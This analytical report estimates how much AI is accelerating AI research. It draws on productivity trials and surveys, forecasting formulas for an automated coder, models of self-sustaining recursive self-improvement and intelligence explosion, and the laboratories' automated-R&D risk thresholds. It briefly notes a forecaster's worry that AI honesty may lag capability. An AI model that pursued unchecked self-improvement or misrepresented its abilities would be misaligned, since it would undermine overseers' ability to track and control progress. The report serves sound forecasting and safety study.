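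Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, and they estimated productivity gains from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, a factor of about 2.5. In March 2026 the median answer for Mythos Preview was a factor of 4. Greenblatt complained that it was unclear what Anthropic had asked or how long staff had spent on their answers. He guessed that the true researcher uplift was a factor of about 1.55, and thought well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

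In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which he wrote before the Mythos announcement, he estimated the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.6 for the start of April, up from 1.4 at the beginning of the year. He put the speed-up of overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2. These figures fit his formula, since a researcher uplift of 1.55 gives an overall pace of 1.18 (own arithmetic). But they are an informed outsider's guesses, and he didn't derive them from company data.

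The October figures reported earlier illustrate the problem with surveys. If Anthropic's staff really were 12 times as productive, overall progress would be almost 3 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of only 1.7 times to AI. Under the same formula, that corresponds to staff being about 3.7 times as productive, or 2.6 times without Greenblatt's adjustment for training runs, which Kwa left out (own arithmetic).

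### Code written and software shipped

Company records don't rely on memory. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to use AI to double their output in a year. The company measured output by merged pull requests, the packages of changes that developers submit for review. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as before.

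Some of that increase came from company-wide trends, so the study compared each developer's change after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Its preferred estimate is a factor of 1.46. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted AI give 1.14 and 1.18, neither significant at the 5% level (factors converted from the study's logarithms). These methods may understate an effect that grows with use, but they show how much of the raw doubling depends on the choice of comparison.

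The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Code review came under strain, as each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The gain was much larger in newer code (44%) than in code from before 2022 (12%, not statistically significant). The company offered unlimited AI use, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

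*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined whether gains in writing code carry through to software releases and use. It studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and published 1.3 times as many releases. The number of new apps in major app stores rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't.

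The economists attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort needed at the next stage, whereas Kwa argued that his elasticity, σ, had to be at least 0.5 at Anthropic. Kwa's parameter is somewhat different, because it describes how one researcher divides time between coding and other work, but putting 0.25 into his formulas is still a useful check. Coders eight times as fast would write only 2.8 times as much code, and researcher uplift would be 2.0. To write eight times as much code, they would have to be about 270 times as fast and spend 1.5% of their time coding (own arithmetic).

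That is absurd, so if substitution at Anthropic is as weak as on GitHub, Kwa's assumption that people use their time sensibly must be wrong, and much of the new code must be of little use. His result is robust to σ only under that assumption. Still, releases are a poor measure of research results. Teams may put more into each release, and a laboratory can benefit from an experiment whose code it never ships.

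### Why the methods disagree

The table puts the results on one scale, where 1 means no change. The speeds for the trials are this report's own conversions from time per task, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Source | Method | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Randomized trial | Speed on chosen tasks | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | Randomized trial | Speed on chosen tasks | 1.22 (0.92–1.61) |
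| METR, late 2025, new developers | Randomized trial | Speed on chosen tasks | 1.04 (0.92–1.18) |
| METR, March 2026 | Survey | Value of own work | 2 |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Survey | Own productivity | 4 |
| Redwood Research, April 2026 | Expert guess | Engineering speed | 1.6 |
| He and colleagues | Developers before and after adoption | Pull requests | 1.46 |
| Demirer and colleagues | Matched developers | Lines; commits; releases | 17.3; 2.8; 1.3 |
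| Kwa | Model based on merged code | Researcher's output | 2.8 |

Much of the spread comes from people doing different work once they have AI. A programmer might now spend 20 hours a week on tasks that AI doesn't speed up and 20 hours on tasks that it makes ten times as fast. That work would take 220 hours without AI, so she might report a factor of 5.5, and a count of output could show the same. But the AI-assisted tasks may mostly be ones she wouldn't have bothered with before. If they are worth a fifth as much as her old work for each hour they would take by hand, the week is worth 60 hours of her old work, a factor of 1.5. A trial that covered only her old tasks would find no speed-up (own arithmetic).

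Greenblatt makes the same point about surveys. People naturally ask how long their current work would take without AI, and he thinks the answer might be 3 to 20 times as long. He recommends asking instead how much faster they would have to work without AI for the extra speed to be as good as having AI. His factor of 1.6 is his answer to the second question, the one that matters for AI progress.

The first trial tested early-2025 tools on people who knew their projects very well, whereas staff at AI laboratories use stronger models, some of them unreleased. The trials are the best evidence that people can misjudge their own speed, but they are weak evidence about laboratories in late 2026. The output studies are more recent and suggest that the typical gain in finished work is far smaller than the gain in lines of code.

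### AI that can do a day's engineering

In 2025, Greenblatt applied this chain of reasoning to AI systems that can complete half of the self-contained engineering tasks that take staff at an AI company eight hours. He expected such systems to arrive in about 1.3 years. He thought these systems would greatly change how engineers worked, but saw only a 15% chance that they would more than double the pace of AI progress.

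His best guess was that they would make engineers twice as fast. Engineering is only part of a laboratory's labour, so this would be equivalent to making all staff 2^0.7, or 1.6, times as fast. Labour is only one input to research, so research would run 1.6^0.6, or 1.3, times as fast. Research accounted for at most 65% of progress, so overall progress would be 1.2 times as fast. If engineers were four times as fast, the overall speed-up would be 1.5. He had chosen these values to be generous, and his central estimate was 1.15. About half of his 15% chance of a larger effect came from ways of speeding up progress that the calculation leaves out, such as AI producing better training data.

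As a check, he drew a smooth curve from a speed-up of 1.05 at the time to 3.6 when AI could do all the programming, which he placed five years away. The curve gave 1.14 after 1.3 years. One commenter objected to bottleneck arguments in general, arguing that people with more resources solve old problems faster and also take on problems that were impractical before.

His own later estimates fit the prediction. In April 2026 he thought Anthropic's best model matched its engineers on tasks of about five hours, and he put the overall speed-up at 1.15 to 1.2. But this is a weak test, since he made both estimates with much the same method.

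The figures from October are more informative. If the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every four months, it rose from five hours in April to eight around the end of June, months earlier than he had predicted, and to 14 by October (own arithmetic). By then AI was making Anthropic's progress an estimated 1.7 times as fast, more than the 1.5 he had considered generous for engineers working four times as fast. He may have been right about systems limited to eight-hour tasks, but that stage was too short to be very reassuring. At a speed-up of 1.15, it would bring later milestones forward by 55 days if it lasted a year and by 18 days if it lasted four months (own arithmetic, without outside growth).

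In the spring, Greenblatt had already raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to a little under 30% (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, 2026). He had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long as METR's measurements implied when the results were easy and cheap to check, but he found that the factor was about 20. Such tasks include building internal tools and writing faster versions of a precisely specified experiment. He wrote that most AI research is different because it needs expensive experiments or good judgement about which ideas to try. He considered the AI's poor judgement the biggest obstacle when he tried to automate small research projects.

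### Two speed-ups in months

Greenblatt's lower April figure of 1.15 and Kwa's figure of 1.8 are reasonable low and high cases for a laboratory's research speed-up. Kwa's figure does not include the adjustment for training runs, but it is close to the 1.7 estimated for Anthropic in October. The table (own arithmetic) shows how much sooner a milestone arrives if the speed-up stays constant until then. The times remaining are those without any help from AI.

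| Research speed-up | 2 years left, no outside growth | 5 years left, no outside growth | 2 years left, capacity doubles yearly | 5 years left, capacity doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 3 months | 8 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| 1.8 | 11 months | 27 months | 7 months | 10 months |

Even the low case is much larger than the few days Christiano attributed to his own work. Uncertainty about the speed-up changes the answer by a factor of three to four, about as much as the choice between the two formulas does when the milestone is five years away.

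A high measured uplift can also shorten a forecast by more than the time it saves. Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe researcher uplift at Anthropic was fourfold, his median forecast for the automated coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years. Almost all of that change would come from learning that AI was already closer to the milestone than he had thought, rather than from expecting faster progress.

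## When the speed-up itself keeps growing

The calculations so far use a constant speed-up from AI. But AI models keep improving, and researchers hand more of their work to each new generation, so a speed-up that looks modest today may be much larger by the time a milestone arrives.

Suppose four years of progress remain at the old pace, and AI tools make progress 15% faster. If the speed-up stays at 15%, the field saves about six months. If it doubles every year, the pace after t years is 1 + 0.15·2^t times the old one. Measured in years of work at the old pace, the field has by then made this much progress:

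t + 0.15·(2^t − 1)/ln 2

The total reaches four after 2.76 years, so the milestone arrives 15 months early. By then the field is moving at twice its old pace. The table repeats the calculation for other distances. The arithmetic is my own and excludes outside growth.

| Years left at the old pace | Months saved by a constant 15% | Months saved if the 15% doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
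| 2 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 15 |
| 10 | 16 | 64 |

Growth in the speed-up hardly matters for a milestone one year away, because it has little time to build up. For a milestone ten years away, it increases the time saved from 16 months to more than five years. The five-year figure is the least certain, because AI's help would have to keep doubling until the field ran almost five times as fast as before, and a shortage of chips could stop the doubling well before then.

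### A forecast from three numbers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a simple model that extrapolates the growth of AI's help with coding. It needs three inputs: today's coding uplift u, the uplift U at which AI can take over coding entirely, and the time D in which u − 1 doubles. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so u − 1 measures AI's contribution. The model assumes that this contribution grows exponentially, which gives

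months until the automated coder = D·log₂[(U − 1)/(u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028 (own arithmetic).

He based the first number on several sources that disagree. He treated 1.04, from METR's second trial of developers, as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's staff had reported a factor of 4, and Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for research labour as a whole. For the doubling time, he started from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. That implies a doubling about every two months, but Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives 3.5 months. He chose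 5 months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly. For the required uplift, he started from the 32 given by the group's full model and lowered it because a company could also let AI do coding tasks less efficiently than people would.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the other two at his medians (own arithmetic).

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
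|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today: 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today: 1.5 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift today: 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time: 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time: 7 months | 30 | February 2029 |
| Uplift required: 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Uplift required: 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift required: 100 | 33 | May 2029 |

An error of a given proportion matters most in the doubling time. If the doubling time is twice as long, so is the wait, whereas halving AI's present contribution adds only one doubling time, or five months. But people disagree most about today's uplift. An uplift of 4 implies 75 times the AI contribution of an uplift of 1.04, which moves the date by 31 months. The low end is hard to believe for late 2026, because the keenest AI users stayed out of the trial behind it. Between uplifts of 1.5 and 4,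 the date moves by 13 months, about as much as when the doubling time changes from 3.5 to 7 months. The required uplift matters least, since even a tenfold disagreement, from 10 to 100, moves the date by only 17 months.

Surveys are a better guide to the doubling time than to today's uplift. If staff always exaggerate AI's contribution (u − 1) by the same factor, the error cancels out of the doubling time. The October polls at Anthropic roughly fit the earlier trend. Reported uplift rose from 4 in March to 12 in October, so AI's contribution doubled every 3.7 months. But an early survey can mislead, because a small error in an uplift close to 1 is a large error in u − 1. If the true starting uplift had been 1.5 instead of 1.25, the doubling time before the correction would have been 2.7 months instead of 2 (own arithmetic). That first survey also covered only 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's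 coding tool.

Under the formulas from Kwa and Greenblatt, a coding uplift of 2 makes overall progress 14% faster, and an uplift of 20 makes it 85% faster. On Kokotajlo's medians, the overall speed-up would therefore start close to the 15% in the opening example and double about every eight months. With four years of work remaining, a 15% speed-up growing at that rate would save 19 months instead of 15 (own arithmetic).

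### Why the forecasters doubt their model

The group's full model can also estimate the date from METR's time horizon or from the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before setting his own inputs.

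Lifland moves his forecast later to allow for mistakes nobody has found yet. An earlier model had predicted a similar milestone for December 2028. He distrusted that model and set his own median at 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. Halstead also thought the new model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030, which he cut to 60%. He suspects AI's reliability and honesty could become the main obstacle. If they improve more slowly than technical skill, uplift will grow more slowly too. But he also cites unpublished results that would point to an earlier date. They suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying, on tasks with checkable answers.

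Until August, the full model also contained a version of the baseline error described earlier. It used today's pace as the pace people would achieve without AI, then added AI's help on top. The group corrected this because AI's help had become too large to ignore, and the error made the model predict the automated coder too early.

A reader of the post raised the more basic objection that a large uplift doesn't show that a company could do without programmers. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their old speed. The uplift is 20, but without the programmers nothing would get finished. The full model allows for this by letting the share of coding tasks that AI can do grow to 100%. The three-number version assumes that AI can do all of them when the uplift reaches 20.

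### When the loop sustains itself

A trend in uplift can continue because AI improves itself or because companies keep buying more chips and hiring more people. To separate these causes, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if human labour and computing power stopped growing. If it would, they call the acceleration self-sustaining.

In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort improves algorithms faster. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, C the capability of AI and R total research effort. If A rises by 1%, algorithms must then improve by more than 1% more per year, or their percentage growth rate won't rise. Part of the effect is direct, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder. The rest goes around the loop. Rearranged, the condition is

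(return to research) × (elasticity of R to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If the product is exactly one, algorithms improve at a steady exponential rate. If it is less than one, improvement slows unless people add more researchers or chips.

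In this model, therefore, full automation of research leads to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement contributes enough to the next one. An AI that did all the research could still run into diminishing returns. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

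The paper estimates two of the three factors from existing data. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1. The capability index rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), and the paper assumes that better algorithms raise it by as much as extra computing power does. For the speed-up to keep growing, the third factor, the gain in research productivity per index point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

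Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview. They assume that AI gave no help in early 2025 and that the index has since risen by 16 points, the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That gives 9% per point. They consider the fourfold gain an overestimate. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, it would raise research effort by a factor of only 2.1, or 5% per point (own arithmetic).

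The threshold is uncertain too. The paper lists an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when every part of AI development is counted. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to 7%, and the paper's own 9% would be enough. If algorithms instead improve 2.5-fold a year, an estimate for the first stage of training the largest models, the threshold rises to 18% (own arithmetic). The calculation gives some reason to think the loop is too weak at present, but it can't rule out that the loop is strong enough.

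Forecasts that coding will be automated very soon don't require a self-sustaining loop. If the index rises 15 points a year, Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time corresponds to 6.25 points. Even when uplift is large, it then grows by at most 12% per point, below the 15% threshold (own arithmetic). AI could take over coding in 2028 with the help of a growing supply of chips, and progress would still slow down if that supply stopped growing.

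A loop that crosses the threshold can also fall back below it. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to build a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computing needs to zero, overall efficiency only doubles (own arithmetic), and the other process then limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as companies have enough computing power to use them. If AI researchers discovered many such algorithms at once, capability would soon stop rising until companies had built more data centres.

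Feedback from revenue to chips and data could strengthen the loop, and the paper shows that it can produce a self-sustaining acceleration even when the research loop is too weak to do so alone. According to the paper, these economic loops will probably work more slowly. They also rely on factories and power stations, and local opposition is already obstructing some construction. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

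### Fast progress that doesn't amplify itself

A loop can save a lot of time without being self-sustaining. If its strength is 0.56 (the ratio of 9% per point to the 15% threshold, before rounding), a 1% gain in algorithms eventually produces another 0.56%, then another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 2.3% (own arithmetic, assuming the loop's strength stays constant).

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies this with a model that includes a delay before better AI speeds up research. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

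R_AI = χ·a/σ

Here a is the amount by which better AI could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R_AI is above one, and their effects fade if it is below one.

This formula doesn't include the speed of research without AI's help. More money or more researchers make progress faster, but they also bring the field to harder problems sooner, and in the basic model the two effects together leave R_AI unchanged. Fast growth on a benchmark therefore doesn't prove that progress is amplifying itself. Conversely, a loop that has only just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary acceleration for some time.

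Burtsev illustrates this with a path on which AGI would arrive in 24 years without any feedback.

| Strength of feedback (a) | Highest R_AI on the path | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

The middle column is this report's calculation from his formula. Feedback at less than a fifth of the critical strength still brings AGI forward by 2.7 years. When feedback barely exceeds the critical strength, AGI comes 11 years earlier, even though R_AI falls back below one well before then. The dates depend on inputs he chose for illustration, including a 24-year wait based on expert surveys, so they aren't forecasts. But they show that the time saved increases gradually as feedback gets stronger, with no sudden change when R_AI passes one.

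The delay limits how fast a strong loop can run. If R_AI is 2 and better AI takes six months to improve research, a small lead in capability can at most double every six months, however much companies spend. The loop can also extend across companies. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each one's improvements help the other with a strength of 0.4. Neither would amplify its own progress alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1 (own arithmetic from Burtsev's formula). If laboratories learn from one another, measuring each one separately could miss this combined effect.

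### Is the loop far too weak?

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He expects AI to eventually improve itself autonomously and to progress rapidly compared with almost any other technology, but he doubts that this will lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

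His main evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was also about 15 minutes, and the July figure was no higher than the average for January through July. Converting the Epoch Capabilities Index score of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models from that period, would predict about four hours, 16 times as long. Anthropic's data point in the same direction. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the company's research tasks but completed none autonomously.

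Naam's figures are good evidence that AI is nowhere near replacing researchers. They are weaker evidence about the loop, because AI can speed up research while people still direct it. The condition in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues requires the number of researchers to stop growing, not that they leave. Burtsev likewise notes that most of the gain can remain with many people still involved, if they can check and use AI's work efficiently. But people's time will run short as AI produces more work to check, and the short tasks in OpenAI's data will then become a serious limit.

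Diminishing returns are a more direct reason to expect a weak loop. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it had cost more. Using an economic model, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That would lower the return to research, and so raise the threshold that AI's help has to reach.

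METR's investigation at Anthropic has produced evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Naam had also argued earlier that it showed no sign of doing so. The Indian Express reports that AI's share of the acceleration has grown over time, and Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has no confidence in that conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

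Estimates of the acceleration have also been rising. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. Anthropic's estimate was 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and METR reached 1.9 by including newer unreleased models. These increases may overstate how fast the loop is strengthening, because part of each comes from better data about the same period. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

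Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's progress instead to its spending on computing power, which they say is growing even faster than the company's capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not cause the acceleration, but laboratories also use chips for experiments and for running AI assistants. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of what METR counts as AI's help may therefore come from using more computing power to run AI assistants rather than from better models. If so, that help would stop growing as soon as the supply of chips did.

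We can apply the same condition to METR's estimate as to Naam's. If AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, Greenblatt's split between algorithms and training runs implies that research runs about 2.05 times as fast. Spread over the 16 points since early 2025, that is 4.5% per point, so the loop would have to be a little over three times as strong to reach the 15% threshold. For the loop to be 5 to 10 times too weak, AI would have to have raised research effort by only 28% to 64% over those 16 points (own arithmetic, assuming that research speed is proportional to effort). METR's findings therefore suggest a stronger loop than Naam's, but still one too weak to sustain itself. But this is an average over nearly two years, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did.

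Dwarkesh Patel expects AI's contribution to jump. In the passage Noahpinion quotes, he points out that AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence in trying many known ideas. The comparison fits the parts of AI research where AI can check results with little compute, such as making code run faster. It fits the design of new models less well because, unlike a proof, a new design needs a large training run to test it.

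### What a 1% push does inside the loop

If AI's help depends only on how capable AI has become, φ(F) already includes it, so a lasting 1% speed-up from outside the feedback loop still divides the remaining time by 1.01, even when the loop is strong.

The growing speed-up in the opening example shortens the wait from 4 years to 2.76. If it comes entirely from better AI, a lasting 1% speed-up from an outside source then saves 10 days, compared with 14 days without the feedback from AI (own arithmetic). The outside speed-up saves fewer days with feedback because there is less time left to shorten.

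A one-off gain of a week also remains a week. When Burtsev writes that small improvements amplify, he means that the gap in capability grows. In the example, the field's pace rises from 1.15 to 2 times the old pace, so a week's lead amounts to about 1.75 times as much capability at the end as at the start (this report's calculation).

If AI's help instead grows on a fixed schedule, for instance because companies install more chips each year, the 1% push saves 7 days instead of 10. A fixed delay between better AI and faster research also reduces the saving slightly, because a faster field makes more progress before the improvement reaches its researchers.

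Contributions that strengthen the loop need a separate calculation. If a new way of using AI in research made the 15% speed-up double every 11 months instead of every 12, the milestone would arrive 25 days sooner (own arithmetic). The method would have no measurable effect on the pace on the day of its release, so an estimate based on its immediate effect would miss all 25 days.

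## What counts as a large acceleration

Whether an acceleration counts as large depends on what it is compared with. A 0.3% speed-up is remarkably large for one person to cause, but too small for any forecaster to change a predicted date. The usual comparisons are one person's expected share of progress, the uncertainty in forecasts, past accelerations, and the thresholds AI companies have set for themselves.

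### One person's share

Christiano guessed that accelerating AI by a few tenths of a percent put him among the 100 people who had accelerated it most, but not among the top ten. If 20,000 people contributed equally to AI progress, each would account for 0.005% of it, so someone responsible for 0.3% would have contributed as much as 60 of them. The 20,000 is only illustrative, but with 5,000 people, that person would still have contributed as much as 15 of them (own arithmetic).

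On the same assumption, a 5% speed-up equals the work of 1,000 average contributors. It is hard to believe any individual could do that much, though an invention or a company might. This comparison ranks contributors but doesn't measure how far the date moved. In a field of a million people, someone who does 100 times the average share speeds up progress by only 0.01%, which saves about nine hours over ten years (own arithmetic, without outside growth).

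### Forecasts and their revisions

Early in 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after his previous forecast. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reason was that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Each revision was about a year and a half. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT's release is 1% to 5% of that, and Habryka's higher estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is 10% to 20% (own arithmetic).

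A forecaster who learned that ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by a month would therefore have little reason to revise the forecast. But if every possible arrival date moves a week earlier, the world loses that week whichever date turns out to be right, so uncertainty about the date doesn't make the shift any smaller. Kokotajlo revised his belief about when the milestone would arrive, whereas a speed-up changes the arrival date itself. Forecasting uncertainty matters when deciding whether a speed-up should alter a plan built around a particular year, but it doesn't determine whether the speed-up did harm.

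Outside evaluators might be unable to detect a 20% acceleration even with a year of a laboratory's internal data. METR used a year of Anthropic's internal scores to estimate an acceleration by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With the same relative precision, the interval for any acceleration below about 27% would have included no change (own arithmetic).

### The acceleration of 2024

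Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. That implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. A 30-point gain would take 3.8 years at the earlier rate and two years at the new one (own arithmetic). A 5% speed-up is small compared with this acceleration, and a 20% speed-up is less than a quarter of its size.

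The change came around the arrival of reasoning models, so a new way of training can nearly double the pace without AI doing much of the research. The jump also makes the choice of baseline important. METR's estimate for Anthropic compares the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, a period almost entirely after the jump. If Anthropic had sped up by 90% in 2024 like the frontier as a whole, its present pace would be about 3.6 times its pace before that speed-up (own arithmetic). The two figures come from different indexes and sets of models, so their product is not a valid estimate, but it shows how two people could describe the same laboratory's acceleration as a factor of 1.9 or 3.6 by choosing different baselines.

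### The laboratories' thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second concerns the pace of progress across models, which Anthropic counts as doubled when one year brings two years' worth of progress at the baseline rate. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity.

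For the second route, Anthropic compares its pace with both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must be plausible that automating research or engineering, rather than adding staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would bring still greater acceleration. The threshold covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so it can apply before the doubling happens.

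Comparing new progress with the fastest earlier progress keeps a slow baseline from making an acceleration look larger than it is. METR suspects that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, doubling that pace would not be enough to count as a large acceleration.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reached the High level if its effect was equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical level required either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

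Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had two levels. A model reached the acceleration level if its use had sped up AI progress substantially, for example twofold, compared with 2020–2024 rates. It reached the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

| Threshold | Compared with | Period | Who decides |
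|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, doubled pace | Expected pace without AI's help, and fastest extended pace without it | A year's progress | Anthropic, with outside review of its risk reports |
| OpenAI, High | Researchers without the assistant, in 2024 | None given | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Critical | Time for a generation of models in 2024 | Several months | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace in 2020–2024 | None given | Google DeepMind |

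OpenAI's High level is far easier to reach than Anthropic's doubling. If a researcher with an assistant counts as two researchers, research is 1.46 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula, and overall progress is 1.31 times as fast. These figures are probably too high, since adding researchers helps less than speeding up the existing ones. A laboratory could therefore reach High when AI has sped up its progress by 30% or less (own arithmetic).

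Google DeepMind's threshold and Anthropic's both refer to a doubling, but Google DeepMind's is easier to reach because its baseline is the rate of progress in 2020–2024. Most of that period came before the jump that Epoch AI measured, so by 2025 frontier progress was already close to twice the baseline rate. Only the requirement that the *use of AI* had caused the acceleration kept the threshold from applying.

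### What the laboratories have found

Anthropic's conclusion changed within seven weeks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reported that internal measures showed no sustained doubling attributable to AI and that outside testing had produced consistent findings. On 2 November, in an amended prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, concluded that this model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in a second amendment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

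The last two statements are compatible because the card covers one released model, while the filing covers the company's whole rate of progress, including what it expects from models it hasn't released. Zinner reports that Anthropic doesn't consider the released model close to replacing its staff. According to The Indian Express, three of the company's unreleased models, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October.

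METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, interpreted its findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. However, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not done so by July.

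Part of this dispute is about a very small difference. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97 and thought the public wording understated it. Both descriptions are accurate. Over a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 amounts to 11 days of progress at the old pace (own arithmetic), far less than anyone can measure.

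OpenAI reported its own crossing a week after Anthropic, in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). As quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that one of the two models it assessed, Astra, meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that the other, Sol, doesn't. Astra is the first model meeting that threshold that OpenAI has deployed outside the company, though it may have used one internally before.

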